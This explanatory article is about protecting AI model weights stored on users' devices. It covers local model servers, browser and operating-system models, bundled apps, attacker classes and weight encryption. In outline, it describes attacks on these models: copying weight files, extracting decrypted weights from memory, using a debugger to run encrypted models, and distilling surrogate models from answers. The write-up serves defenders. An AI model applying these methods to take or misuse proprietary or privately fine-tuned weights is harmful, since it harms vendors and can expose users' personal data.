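# Protecting AI model weights on users' machines from other software and websites

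## How AI software stores and runs a model on a user's machine

Many programs now run AI models on the user's own computer or phone, where the models can work offline and cost nothing per request. Such a program has to keep the model's weights, the trained numbers that determine what the model does, on the machine. Anyone who has the weights and the matching software can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Others want to keep theirs secret, and may have to protect them from websites open in the user's browser, other programs on the machine, and the device owner, who has full control of the machine. What each of these can access depends on where the software stores the weights and how it lets other software use them.

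### Weights, quantisation and adapters

To run a language model, the software splits the input text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a series of layers, which multiply them by large tables of numbers called weights. The result is a score for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The program that does this is generic and often free. The developer spent money on data and computing time to produce the weights, so those few gigabytes are effectively the whole model.

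Common file formats make those gigabytes easy to move. One is GGUF, which comes from ggml, an open-source library for running models. According to its specification, *gguf.md*, one aim of the format is for a single file to hold everything a program needs to load the model. The file starts with a short header and labelled facts about the model, including its architecture. It then lists the dimensions and position of each weight table, followed by the weights themselves. Someone who copies the file needs only a program that reads GGUF to run the model. A vendor's own format may be harder to interpret, but the software around it is sometimes public. *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM* (Chen and Iyengar, 2025) explains that LiteRT-LM, the engine Google uses to run its Gemini Nano model inside the Chrome browser, is fully open source.

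The size of the file in bytes is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. Three billion weights at 16 bits each take up 6 gigabytes. Quantisation shrinks the file by storing each weight in fewer bits, which makes it less precise. Apple (2025) used 2 bits for most of the weights in its on-device model of about 3 billion. Using 2 bits for every weight would bring 6 gigabytes down to roughly 0.75, but the true figure is a little higher because Apple kept 4 bits for the table that turns tokens into numbers. After further training to make up for the compression, the model lost little quality. It did about 4.6% worse on MGSM, a test of school mathematics in several languages, and 1.5% better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

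A quantised copy is therefore still worth stealing. Developers can also train it further. Hugging Face's *GGUF*, a documentation page for the company's widely used Transformers library, describes how the library expands a quantised file back to 32-bit numbers for this purpose. The expansion does not restore the lost precision, but the model works. Developers also quantise models for data centres. Ollama (2026), which makes software for running models locally, added support in June for a 4-bit format from the chip maker NVIDIA, so models optimised for data centres in that format can now run on a Mac.

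An adapter is a small add-on set of weights that specialises a base model for a task or user. The usual method of training one is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* describes for app developers how training leaves the original weights frozen and changes only small extra tables within the model's network. Suppose one of the model's tables has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, or about 4.2 million weights. A LoRA adapter of rank 32, the rank Apple's toolkit uses, adds two thin tables of 2,048 by 32. Together these hold about 131,000 numbers, about 3% as many as the original table. When the software runs the model, it adds the product of the two thin tables to the original.

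An adapter for Apple's model takes up about 160 megabytes. One base model can serve many features, each with its own adapter. Chen and Iyengar see this as the main advantage, since a device has no room for a separate multi-billion-weight model for every feature. An adapter is useless without its base model and works with only one version of it. Apple tells developers to train a new adapter for each new version of the base model, and its toolkit does not work with version 27 of its operating systems or later. If an app maker builds on someone else's model, the adapter may be the only part it made and has to protect.

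### One request, from the application to the weights and back

Ollama's main product is a local model server, a program that loads a model and answers requests from other programs on the same machine. A note-taking application, for example, can request a summary by sending a short message over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use. The message contains the name of a model and a prompt. In Ollama's example, the model is Google's Gemma 3 and the prompt is a question about why the sky is blue.

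The message goes to 127.0.0.1, a loopback address, which a machine uses to reach itself and which other machines cannot reach directly. The operating system uses the message's port number to determine which program should receive it. Ollama uses port 11434 by default. This port is the server's local interface, through which other software reaches the model. The local interface does not require authentication, so the server answers the note-taking application without checking what it is, and would do the same for any other program on the machine.

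The application and the server are separate processes. A process is a running program with its own area of memory, and the user account it runs under determines which files it may open. On Linux, Ollama's standard installer sets up the server to run under its own account, named "ollama", and the models are stored in a folder that belongs to the server. On macOS and Windows, Ollama stores them in the user's home folder, where other programs that the same person runs can normally read them. Depending on the folder's permissions, the Linux arrangement can keep an ordinary program from reading the model file, but it does not restrict access to the server's port, because processes under every account on the machine share the loopback address.

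If the model is not yet in memory, the server now loads it from disk. The weights go into the memory of the graphics processor (GPU) if they fit there, into the machine's main memory if there is no suitable GPU, or partly into each. Ollama lists a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion weights as taking up 42 gigabytes, all on the GPU. The same model would need 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. The server then generates text one token at a time and sends it to the application with some timing figures. It keeps the model in memory for five minutes by default, in case another request arrives.

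The note-taking application received a summary and never read the weights. To get the weights, a program would have to read the file on disk, read the memory of the server or the GPU, or find a function of the local interface that returns more than text. Encrypting the file would protect only the copy on disk, because the processor needs the weights in usable form while it computes. The operating system, and a device owner who controls it, can read ordinary memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose memory the ordinary operating system cannot read, and it exists for cases where the machine's own administrator is not trusted.

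### Five common arrangements

Ollama is a **local model server**. The user, or an application acting for the user, chooses the models, and one server can hold several of them for any number of applications. As part of its normal work, the server downloads model weights from Ollama's online library, and uploads them when a user with an account pushes their own model to the library for other people to download and run.

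**A model supplied by the browser.** Chrome on desktop computers offers web pages functions for summarising, proofreading and similar tasks, along with the more general Prompt API. Most of them use Gemini Nano, and Google (2024) says website developers therefore don't have to deploy or manage their own model. According to Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025), when a page first calls one of these functions, Chrome runs a small test program on the GPU to estimate its speed, then downloads a model variant to match, such as one with 4 billion or 2 billion weights. A machine without an adequate GPU can still run the model on its main processor if it meets other requirements. If it doesn't, Chrome downloads nothing. For functions that need an adapter, such as proofreading, Chrome downloads the adapter along with the base model.

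According to Android Authority's *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI* (2026), the download takes up about 4 gigabytes once installed, but Chrome requires about 20 gigabytes of free space before it will begin. The weights are stored in an ordinary file, weights.bin, in the folder where Chrome keeps the user's browser data. Web pages have no direct access to this file. They send text to the browser and get text back, and all sites use the same copy on disk.

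Chrome replaces the model with a complete new download whenever Google releases an update. It deletes the model when the disk runs short of space, or when the machine or its user has gone 30 days without meeting the conditions for having it. Google warns developers that deletion can happen in the middle of a session. Deletion removes only Chrome's own copy, not any copies made elsewhere.

**A model supplied by the operating system.** Apple includes a language model with its recent systems. Apple's *SystemLanguageModel* documents the programming interface that apps use to reach it. An app passes a prompt to the system, and a system background process generates the output. Apple changes the model through ordinary system updates and has so far issued three versions, the latest with system version 27.0.

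An app sandbox is a set of limits the operating system places on a single app. The app can open its own files but not other apps' files or most system files, even though the same person uses them all. A sandboxed app can therefore use a system model without being able to read the model's file, provided the system keeps that file where the app can't open it. Phone systems sandbox every app from an app store, but many desktop programs run without a sandbox and can open any file the user's account can open.

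Apple's 2026 generation has two on-device models, one with 3 billion weights and one with 20 billion, the larger only for its most capable devices. The larger model would take up too much memory if the software loaded all of it, as is usual, so the device keeps the full set of weights in flash storage. For each prompt, the software loads the groups of weights that suit the request alongside a core that is always active, and it changes the selection from time to time as it writes the answer. Between 1 and 4 billion weights are active at once. A snapshot of memory at a single moment would therefore probably contain only part of the model stored on the device.

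**A model bundled in an app.** The developer ships the weights with the application, and the application's own process loads them. Mozilla.ai's llamafile goes further and can pack a model's weights and the software to run them into one executable file. *llamafile Reloaded* announces the tool's latest rebuild, which keeps this feature. A bundled model needs no separate server or shared copy, but anyone who obtains the application also obtains the model. *Apple Sharpens Its GenAI Profile*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that good models are too large, and phone memory too small, for many developers to bundle one in a phone app. Some apps avoid part of the problem by downloading weights after installation. Apple recommends this for adapters, so that each user downloads only the one that matches their system version. Downloading the weights later does little to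 keep them secret, since they still end up on the user's device.

**A website can also send its visitors a model and run it with code inside the page.** Google's LLM Inference API, which Chen and Iyengar place one level above LiteRT-LM, has a JavaScript version for developers who want to do this with open models. The site chooses the model and pays to deliver it. The browser can keep the file between visits and stores it under the site's origin, which is the scheme (such as https), host name and port that identify a website to the browser. Under the same-origin policy, the browser stops a page from reading data that belongs to another origin, so a second site cannot simply read the first site's stored model. However, a person who controls the browser can save the weights, because they reach the machine through an ordinary download.

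### The difference from a cloud service

With a cloud service, the weights stay on the provider's computers. In 2025, Ollama introduced a hosted service for models too large for a personal computer. It offers the same interface as the local server, so the note-taking application could send its request there with little change beyond the address and the addition of an API key, a secret string that identifies the account. The application would get a summary back in the same form, and the user would not need Ollama on the machine. Apple divides the work similarly, sending requests that need a larger model to Private Cloud Compute, its server system.

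A cloud service sends users a model's outputs but not its weights. The provider can refuse requests, limit how many an account sends, or withdraw the model. It can also run checks on its own machines, where users cannot remove them. A vendor that ships weights to users' devices loses most of this control over any copy that leaves its software, because that copy can run on a machine the vendor has no connection to.

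## Deciding which weights need secrecy and from whom

Protecting weights costs money and often makes software slower or harder to use, so a developer first has to decide which weights are worth hiding and from which attackers.

The best-known guidance on securing model weights, a 2024 report by the American policy research organisation RAND, covers the most advanced models, which take up terabytes and run on servers that the developer controls. It lists 38 methods of attack and rates how feasible each is for five classes of attacker. These range from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The models' size helps the defender, because a thief who has broken into a server still has to send a very large amount of data out of the building, as *Aggressive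 Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, a 2026 paper on stealing weights from data centres, points out. A model on a laptop is a few gigabytes, and the thief may own the laptop. One of RAND's 38 methods is to look for extra, less secure copies of the data, and a vendor that ships a model to its users creates millions of such copies.

Guidance for models on other people's machines is newer, and sources disagree about how much protection is possible. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) is for companies that run a provider's model on their own equipment. It separates the theft of stored files and keys from theft at runtime, when a compromised process holds the decrypted weights, and it recommends releasing weights only to machines that can prove what software they are running. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome*, from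 the open-source project behind the browser, aim to stop hostile code from running and user information from leaking between origins, but they describe hiding weights from the person using Chrome as "not feasible". Both positions make sense for their products, because a supplier to businesses can refuse to send weights to unsuitable hardware, while Chrome has to run on whatever people own.

### What there is to hide

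Openly published weights need no secrecy. RAND notes that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. Google, for example, released Gemma 4 in April under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to The Next Web (2026). A program that runs Gemma 4 should still stop other software from using the model without permission or swapping the file for a tampered one, but it has no reason to encrypt the weights.

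A vendor with proprietary weights, by contrast, wants to be the only one to profit from them. These weights may be a whole model or just an adapter for a public one. A competitor might want a copy without planning to run it, because weights can also reveal some of the techniques used in training, as Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up to its 2024 report.

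A private fine-tune is a model or adapter that a person or company has trained further on its own records, and those records are often the main secret. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) tested how easily fine-tuned models reveal personal details from their training data. They trained LoRA adapters for four models of roughly one to two billion weights, on data that included 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each repeated between 1 and 50 times. They then gave each model the text that came just before an address or number and checked whether it filled in the rest. Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 16% of the details it had seen five times, 64% of those seen ten times and 95% of those seen twenty times. Gemma 3 1B reproduced almost none at ten repetitions but 62% at fifty, so no single number of repetitions is safe for every model.

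The attacker in this experiment could only send prompts and read answers, which a website may be able to do. The attacker also had to know the text leading up to the secret. Someone who holds the weights can do more, such as measure the probability the model assigns to each phone number in a long list of candidates.

Personal fine-tunes are probably among the riskier weights to expose. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that models memorise more when the dataset is small, when training continues after the model has stopped improving on held-out examples, and when a detail is rare and hard to predict. Someone who trains a model on a few hundred of their own emails could easily meet all of these conditions. In one test, the researchers attached an invented patient identifier to each clinical case in a set. After training, they gave the model only the identifier and asked for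 the diagnosis, which it could get right only by having memorised that patient or by a lucky guess. Stopping the training earlier removed much of the memorisation but not all.

Stronger remedies exist, but they can make the model less useful. Differentially private training limits how much any one example can change the model and adds random noise. When Noor and colleagues used it, they extracted nothing in 9,600 attempts, but Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy on a test of logical inference between sentences fell from 79% to 47%, where guessing would get about 33%. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues propose training two models on separate halves of the data and penalising the first wherever it is much more confident than the second. This brought memorisation close to the level of an untrained model, with little loss of usefulness. Deleting names before training is not enough, because attackers can often reconstruct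 them from the context, according to *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026). The safest policy is to protect a model tuned on private records as strictly as the records themselves. Chromium has a similar rule that developers should treat weights trained on data from a user's device like other sensitive data.

### Who might take it

The possible attackers, roughly from weakest to strongest, are:

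1. **A website open in the user's browser.** It cannot open files, but it may be able to send requests to a local interface or use a model that the browser supplies.
2. **Another machine on the same network.** It cannot reach the loopback address, so it can use the model only if the server accepts outside connections. If the server does, no browser rules limit what the machine can send.
3. **A program under a different account on the same machine.** It can reach the loopback address, but it cannot open the weight file if the file's permissions exclude other accounts.
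4. **A program under the same account.** Unless the operating system sandboxes it, it can open any file the user can open. On some systems it can also read the memory of the user's other programs.
5. **The device owner, with administrator rights.** The owner can read every file and all ordinary memory, and can replace the software that is supposed to enforce the rules.
6. **Someone with physical access.** They can remove the disk, start the machine from another system or attach equipment to the memory.

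The order is only approximate. A thief with a locked, encrypted laptop can do less than its owner, who knows the password and has unlimited time. An owner can control the operating system and also has physical access to the hardware, but a defence may cover only one of these. *TZ-LLM* (2025), a design for running language models in the protected hardware of Arm chips, treats the phone's main operating system as hostile but does not cover physical attacks on memory.

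An attacker can also gain the access of one higher on the list. Underhill (2026), in *DEF CON 34*, reports on ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp, a widely used open-source program for running models, that researchers presented at that security conference. They included critical memory-safety flaws, which can let someone who only sends data to a program run their own code inside it. A website that did this to a local model server would have all the server's access to files. Running the server under an account with few rights is therefore worthwhile even for a developer worried only about websites.

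The table shows what each attacker can normally get from an ordinary installation, without special hardware.

| Attacker | Published weights | Vendor's proprietary weights | Private fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | Nothing secret; free use of the model if the browser or server allows it | Answers, which can train a surrogate | Answers, which may contain personal details |
| Another machine on the network | Nothing secret; free use if the server accepts outside connections | Answers, on the same condition | Answers, on the same condition |
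| Program under a different account | Nothing secret; free use through the loopback address | Answers; also the file if its permissions are loose | Answers; also the file if its permissions are loose |
| Program under the same account | Nothing secret; free use | The file, unless a sandbox or separate account blocks access | The file, unless a sandbox or separate account blocks access |
| Device owner | Not an attacker | The file and the decrypted weights in memory | Own model: not an attacker. Employer's model: the file |
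| Someone with physical access | Nothing secret | The file, unless disk encryption stops them | The file, unless disk encryption stops them |

"Answers" applies only if the local interface returns nothing but text. An attacker who can trigger a function that uploads whole models, such as Ollama's, can get the weights without reading the disk.

The device owner's row matters most for planning. The usual tools, file permissions and disk encryption, help protect an owner who has tuned a model on their own diary, but they do little for a vendor that wants to keep its model from its customers, because the customers control those tools.

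### Four kinds of harm

The most complete loss is an **exact copy** of the weights. RAND notes that to run the model, someone with the weights needs only its architecture and enough computing power. A GGUF file includes the architecture, and a model built for a phone needs little computing power.

Researchers have shown that this kind of theft can be easy. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), an early large study of machine-learning models in phone apps, ran apps with encrypted models on a phone and collected the decrypted models from memory. According to a summary in *NeuroDeX* (2025), 41% of the apps in the study had no protection, and the researchers could still extract models from 66% of the rest. *NeuroDeX* also describes a later tool, DeMistify, that extracted models from apps and got 82.73% of them to run. Most of these models were far smaller than a language model, but language models have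 the same weakness because encryption protects only the copy on disk.

A **surrogate model** is a model that an attacker trains on the original's answers. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), a paper on protecting sensitive data in machine learning, distinguishes training a surrogate from stealing the weight file. The surrogate can have a different architecture, and it can be useful even if its decisions sometimes differ from the original's. A surrogate that closely imitates the original can also repeat its mistakes.

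**Unauthorised use** means getting answers from a model without the right to use it, which an attacker can do without copying the model. *LM-Scout* (2025) examined 181 Android apps that use language models and found that 127 did not properly prevent outsiders from using the model behind the app. When that model is on a server, the developer pays for the extra requests. When it is local, the requests drain the user's battery and slow their machine, and may also reveal their private information if the model was trained on it.

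The fourth harm is the **loss of safeguards**. Copying the weights into other software leaves behind any safety filter that is separate from them.

A defence against one of these harms may not prevent another. Encrypting the weight file makes an exact copy harder to get, but a website that can send prompts to the model can still use it and train a surrogate model on its answers.

### Why one success is enough

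A vendor's model can be on a huge number of machines. Google (2026) said Gemini Nano was available on over 140 million devices. They do not all have the same version, but each version is identical on very many of them. Someone who extracts a version from one device can publish it, and the vendor cannot take it back.

Even if each attempt to steal the weights is unlikely to succeed, at least one of many attempts may well succeed. If each attempt has probability *p* of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 0.1% chance per attempt, 1,000 attempts succeed at least once about 63% of the time. Real attackers can improve their odds by choosing the machine. They can buy an old phone that no longer gets security updates, or remove the manufacturer's restrictions from one they already own. The weights are therefore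 only as secure as the weakest machine that receives them. Encrypting every copy with a different key doesn't change this, since the decrypted weights are the same.

The damage can also extend beyond one product. *Mind Your Weight(s)* found that several apps often shared the same protected model. The 18 different models extracted in the study affected 347 apps, or 43% of the apps with protected models.

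A private fine-tune is usually on only one or a few machines, so breaking into a stranger's phone does not reveal it. Unauthorised use also harms one user at a time. A measure that works on 99% of machines therefore protects 99% of users from these harms, and it can be well worth having even if it would never keep a vendor's model secret.

### Is a small model worth stealing?

A vendor might answer that on-device models are weak and soon outdated, so hardly anyone will bother to steal one. Google's decisions partly support this. *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* (Chou and Chang, 2026) presents the openly published Gemma 4 models as the foundation for the next generation of Gemini Nano. Anyone who wants something close to Gemini Nano 4 can legally download its base for free, so a thief would gain only whatever Google added, such as performance improvements. The models' abilities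 are also modest. In Android Authority's *I tested Google’s upcoming Gemini Nano 4* (2026), both preview versions miscounted the r's in "strawberry".

The argument is much weaker for a vendor that has published nothing similar, or whose adapter contains the results of years of specialised work. On-device models are also getting larger, and one of Apple's has 20 billion weights. An outdated model can still do harm. A phone number that a model memorised last year is probably still in use, and a copy of last year's model may help an attacker find inputs that fool this year's. *NeuroDeX* describes earlier research in which Huang and colleagues compared models in Android apps with public ones and used the similarities to design such inputs. Building on a published model therefore leaves less to steal but gives attackers a similar model to practise on.

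A vendor can decide whether its model's weights need secrecy by comparing what a thief could do with that model and with the best free model of the same size. If the difference is very small, the vendor should probably focus on protecting the local interface instead, because websites and other programs can misuse a user's model even if its weights are ordinary.

### Copying by querying

An attacker who cannot get the file can still write or gather a large set of prompts, record the model's answers, and train a surrogate model to produce similar ones. Developers call this distillation or model extraction. It works through any channel that returns text. Locking the weights inside protected hardware does not prevent it, because the hardware still has to output the answers.

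Companies that host models have seen this on a large scale. Lawfare, a law and national security site, reports that Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to Chinese laboratories using 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google described an attack that sent 100,000 queries to Gemini. CyberScoop reports that three US security agencies later described a wider campaign that used billions of tokens.

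A host can at least look for such patterns and close accounts. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last as methods of detecting and limiting distillation improve. That argument does not apply when the model is on the attacker's own machine, because they can query it without an account or a provider's rate limit.

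Hardware speed limits how quickly an attacker can collect answers from the model. One million answers of 300 tokens each come to 300 million tokens, which would take one machine about 87 days at 40 tokens a second, or 87 machines one day. Phones are slower. Android Authority measured an average of about 19 tokens a second for the faster preview version of Gemini Nano 4 and about 5 tokens a second for the more capable one. At those speeds, a single phone would need roughly six months with the faster version and nearly two years with the other. A computer with a good graphics processor can be much faster than 40 tokens a second, especially if it works on many prompts at once.

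An attacker may also need fewer than a million answers. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six extraction methods with 1,000 queries each, which would take a little over two hours at the same speed and length. The target was a Llama model with 70 billion weights, and each surrogate was a Llama model with 8 billion. After training, the surrogates averaged between 56% and 61% on six tests of knowledge and reasoning. The smaller model was already capable before the attack, so these scores do not show how much it learned from the answers.

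The results also show that a surrogate can be far from a copy. Two methods produced surrogates with almost the same average score, about 61%, but one surrogate's answers were much more like the target's. When the researchers raised the number of queries from 100 to 10,000 for four of the methods, accuracy stayed about level for one, rose slightly for another and fell for the other two. This suggests that the choice of prompts and training method matters as much as the number of answers, though it is weak evidence about attacks with millions of queries.

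Liu and colleagues also tested programs that try to detect extraction from the queries alone. Two of them recognised an attack that generated its prompts from templates and follow-up questions, but they largely failed to tell ordinary-looking extraction prompts from normal use. A detector built into a vendor's local software would have the same weakness, and the device owner could remove the detector.

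A website that could send prompts to a model on its visitors' machines could spread the work across them. At 40 tokens a second, 10,000 visitors who each left the page open for twelve and a half minutes would be enough to produce the same million answers.

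## Restricting and encrypting the weight files

Copying a 4-gigabyte weight file from a laptop's disk takes seconds and produces the model itself, while training a surrogate on the model's answers can take months and produces only an imitation. A developer can make copying harder by restricting which programs may open the file, encrypting it, or both. These measures work mainly against other programs on the machine and, to a much smaller extent, against the device owner. They change little for websites, which cannot open the file anyway.

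### From download to deletion

On a desktop computer, programs that run under the user's account can usually access all of that user's files, whereas a phone gives each app its own sandbox. The table covers the life cycle of an unencrypted weight file, assuming that a desktop program keeps the file in the user's own folders and a phone app keeps it in the app's private storage.

| Stage | Desktop: another program under the same account | Phone: another app | Either: the device owner |
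|---|---|---|---|
| Download | Can read the file as it arrives | No access | Can save the file, or try requesting it directly from the vendor's server |
| Storage | Can copy the file | No access | Can copy the file, on a phone often only after removing the manufacturer's restrictions |
| Loading | Can copy the file; on some systems can also watch the process that loads it | No access | Can capture the weights as the software reads them |
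| Use in memory | Can read the weights on some systems | No access, unless the system or the GPU has a flaw | Can read the weights |
| Update | Can copy the old and new versions | No access | Can copy both versions |
| Deletion | Keeps any copy it made, and may find others in backups | No access | Keeps any copy, and may recover deleted data |

Developers can easily overlook the need to protect the download. An encrypted connection stops other people on the network from reading the file on its way to the user. But if the vendor's server gives the file to anyone who asks, protecting it on the user's machine achieves very little. A vendor that wants to keep the weights secret has to check who is requesting the file, or encrypt it before sending it.

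Updating or deleting a model can leave old weights on the disk. According to Google, Chrome keeps using the old model while it downloads the new one in the background, so both are on the disk for a time. When Chrome deletes the base model, it keeps the related adapters for another 30 days. A program that did the same with adapters trained on private records would leave the more sensitive weights on the disk. Ordinary deletion only marks the disk space as free, so someone with physical access may be able to recover the data if the disk is unencrypted.

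A phone's sandbox protects users better than it protects vendors. It stops a malicious app from reading a model that another app has fine-tuned on the user's messages. But someone who wants a vendor's model can install the vendor's app on their own phone, or take apart the app's package on a computer, where the sandbox doesn't apply. In *SoK*, a review of attacks on AI models in phone apps, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) consider this kind of attack more practical than one that requires control over what another person feeds into a model.

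### How Gemini Nano's weights left Chrome

Google has offered Gemini Nano in Chrome since 2024. Chrome Canary 128, a test version from that year, stored the weights as an ordinary file in the user's browser data folder. People copied the file and posted it publicly. An undated page on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, lists the Chrome version that one copy came from. The person who posted it wrote that they did not own the model and had only extracted the weights.

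This took very little skill. The file was apparently in TFLite, a common Google format for models on phones and other small devices, and Google's free software could run it. Any program running under the user's account could have made the same copy. Hugging Face did not track downloads of this copy, so its page does not show how widely it spread.

Chrome now downloads a weight file of about 4 gigabytes, weights.bin. In May 2026 the file alarmed users, many of whom had never asked for it, and some thought it was a virus or spyware. Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026) quotes Google's reply that the model runs scam detection and functions for web developers without sending the user's data to the cloud. In February, Google had begun to introduce a setting that removes the model and stops Chrome from downloading it again, although Android Authority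 could not yet find the setting on a Mac.

Google did not mention encryption or secrecy in its statement. Chrome still keeps the file with the user's browser data, so other programs running under the same account can normally copy it, as they could in 2024. This is consistent with Chromium's position that hiding weights from the browser's user is not feasible. Stricter folder permissions would keep out other programs, but the people who copied the 2024 file probably did so on their own machines, where they could have changed the permissions.

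### Keeping other programs away from the file

The operating system records which accounts may read or change each file, but on a desktop it usually doesn't check which program is requesting access. If a person's text editor can read a file, a malicious game that the same person installed can normally read it too.

A separate service account avoids this problem. The installer creates an account that only the model server uses and makes it the owner of the model folder. It then removes read permission for everyone else, including any groups the user belongs to, and runs the server under the new account. Other programs can still send prompts to the server, but to copy the weights they would need administrator rights, a flaw in the server, or a server function that sends out whole models. Ollama's standard installer sets up such an account on Linux but not on macOS or Windows.

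The permissions have to cover every copy. If the installer first downloads the model to the user's temporary folder, or a backup program writes it to a drive that anyone can read, the permissions on the final folder don't protect those copies. The restrictions also make models less convenient to manage, because moving or deleting one may require an administrator's password.

On a phone, the operating system's maker can supply the model through a system service, such as Android's AICore. *On-Device Language Models* (2024), a review of the field, compares AICore to Android's location and notification services. AICore distributes and runs Gemini Nano, so apps can use it without including a model of their own. As with Apple's system model, the apps never get the weight file.

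System services protect a model from ordinary apps, but an owner who has removed the phone's restrictions can read the system's files as well. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) found the model of one Android system service stored without encryption, and they point out that someone with privileged access could have captured even an encrypted model as it loaded. Ordinary developers cannot add system services to other people's phones, so those who want to ship their own weights and keep them secret usually encrypt them.

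### Encrypting the file

Encryption at rest makes a stored file unreadable without a key. Most phones and many laptops encrypt the whole disk, which protects the weights if someone steals the machine while it is switched off. But once the user has unlocked the disk, the system gives the decrypted file to any program with permission to read it. To stop those programs from reading the weights, the developer has to encrypt the model separately and control which programs can use the key.

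Apple offers this for Core ML, its framework for running models inside apps. Pastuszak (2026), in *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc*, examined Apple's tools to find out how the scheme works. Its main steps are:

1. The developer creates a key with Xcode, Apple's programming tool. The key is for AES-128, a standard cipher with so many possible keys that an attacker could not realistically guess the right one.
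2. Xcode compiles the model and encrypts it while building the app. The developer can include the encrypted model in the app's package or have the app download it later.
3. Xcode uploads the key to Apple's server, so the key is not in the package.
4. When the user first opens the app, the device requests the key from Apple. The request identifies the key, the model and the developer's team.
5. FairPlay, Apple's copy-protection system, handles the key on the device, which stores it in a protected form for later use.
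6. When the app needs the model, FairPlay decrypts it so that Core ML can run it. From this point, the weights are in memory in plain form.

Someone who copies the app's package therefore gets a model they cannot read. Pastuszak could not recover the key or the weights, because Apple deliberately made FairPlay's code hard to follow. This suggests that breaking the scheme takes much more work than copying a file, though one consultant's failed attempt does not prove that it is unbreakable.

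Pastuszak still managed to use the model by attaching a debugger, a tool for inspecting and controlling a running program, to the app and sending the model his own inputs. The encryption prevented copying of the weights but did not stop someone who controlled the device from using the model without authorisation. Such a person can also collect the model's answers to train a surrogate.

Everyone who installs the same package receives the same encrypted model, so the same key must open every copy. If anyone extracts that key from a single device, the encryption no longer protects any copy of that version.

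### Where to keep the key

The worst place to store the decryption key is inside the app. *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), a 2024 review by Nayan, Guo and colleagues, warns that an attacker can find the key in the app package and use it to decrypt the model. The attacker doesn't need to run the app.

A server can check who is asking before it releases a key. It can also refuse new requests for a version the vendor has withdrawn, though devices that already have the key may keep using it. The check is only useful if attackers cannot easily fake the information it relies on. Some companies that sell ready-made models to app developers make the software verify a licence before it decrypts the model. *Mind Your Weight(s)*, the early study of phone apps, found that developers often shipped these licences without protection. In 60 cases, apps from different companies used the same licence,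 and one licence appeared in the apps of 12 companies.

Once a key is on the device, the program can put it in the operating system's key store. The protection this gives differs between systems:

- Windows' standard method ties encrypted data to the user's account, so by default another program under that account can ask Windows to decrypt it.
- The macOS keychain can limit an entry to particular programs.
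- Phones normally reserve a key for the app that created it, and many can keep it in separate hardware that lets the app use the key without ever reading it.

A good key store can therefore stop another program from decrypting a stolen file, but it does not hide the weights after the app has decrypted them.

Decrypting a small weight file takes little time. Nayan and colleagues found that AES decryption on a Pixel 6 phone took 0.02 seconds for a 1-megabyte file and less than ten seconds for the largest model they tested, at 1.34 gigabytes. At that rate, decrypting a 4-gigabyte language model could take up to half a minute each time the software loaded it, which users would notice. Software that makes good use of a processor's built-in AES instructions can be much faster.

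### Why decrypted weights are exposed in memory

The processor normally needs the weights in unencrypted form, so the software has to decrypt them first. Anyone who can read the software's memory at that point can copy the weights, however strong the encryption on the file. Homomorphic encryption, a way of calculating directly with encrypted numbers, would remove the need to decrypt them, but Nayan and colleagues consider it far too slow for real applications.

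Adding more layers of encryption doesn't protect models once the app has decrypted them in memory. *Mind Your Weight(s)* describes a loan app that encrypted each of its models, packed them into one archive, and encrypted the archive too. The researchers still found decrypted models in the app's memory. They also extracted models from an app that encrypted both its models and the code that ran them.

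Many apps leave the weights in memory after use, which makes them easier to extract. Of the 15 extracted models that the study describes individually, the researchers captured 12 just as the app was about to release the memory, so the app had not erased them. Overwriting the weights as soon as the app no longer needs them leaves less time for an attack. It doesn't protect them while the model is running, and a local model server may keep a language model loaded for minutes between requests.

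On Windows, another program can normally read this memory if both are ordinary programs running under the same account. macOS and many versions of Linux restrict such access. A separate service account protects the memory on all three systems, because an ordinary program cannot normally read the memory of a process that belongs to another account. On a phone, the sandbox provides the same protection. None of these measures stops a device owner with administrator rights, so some vendors use a trusted execution environment (TEE).

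### What researchers found in real apps

*Mind Your Weight(s)*, a paper presented at USENIX Security in 2021, measured how often phone apps encrypt their models and how well the encryption works. The study collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores. It searched them for known machine-learning software and for files that looked like models, and identified 1,468 apps with models on the device. Encrypted data looks almost perfectly random, so the study measured the randomness of each file to determine whether the developer had encrypted it.

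Overall, 41% of these apps used no encryption, compared with 74% on Google Play and 34% on 360 Mobile Assistant, one of the Chinese stores.

The researchers then selected 82 apps that appeared to use encryption and tried to extract the models from memory. They could get the machine-learning function to start in only 29, partly because many of the others required a local phone number or bank account. They extracted models from 18 of those 29, which is 62%, not the 66% reported in the paper. This rate does not apply to all 866 apps with encrypted models, because the researchers favoured popular models when choosing what to test. They also used simple methods and allowed only two hours per app, so a determined attacker might have done better.

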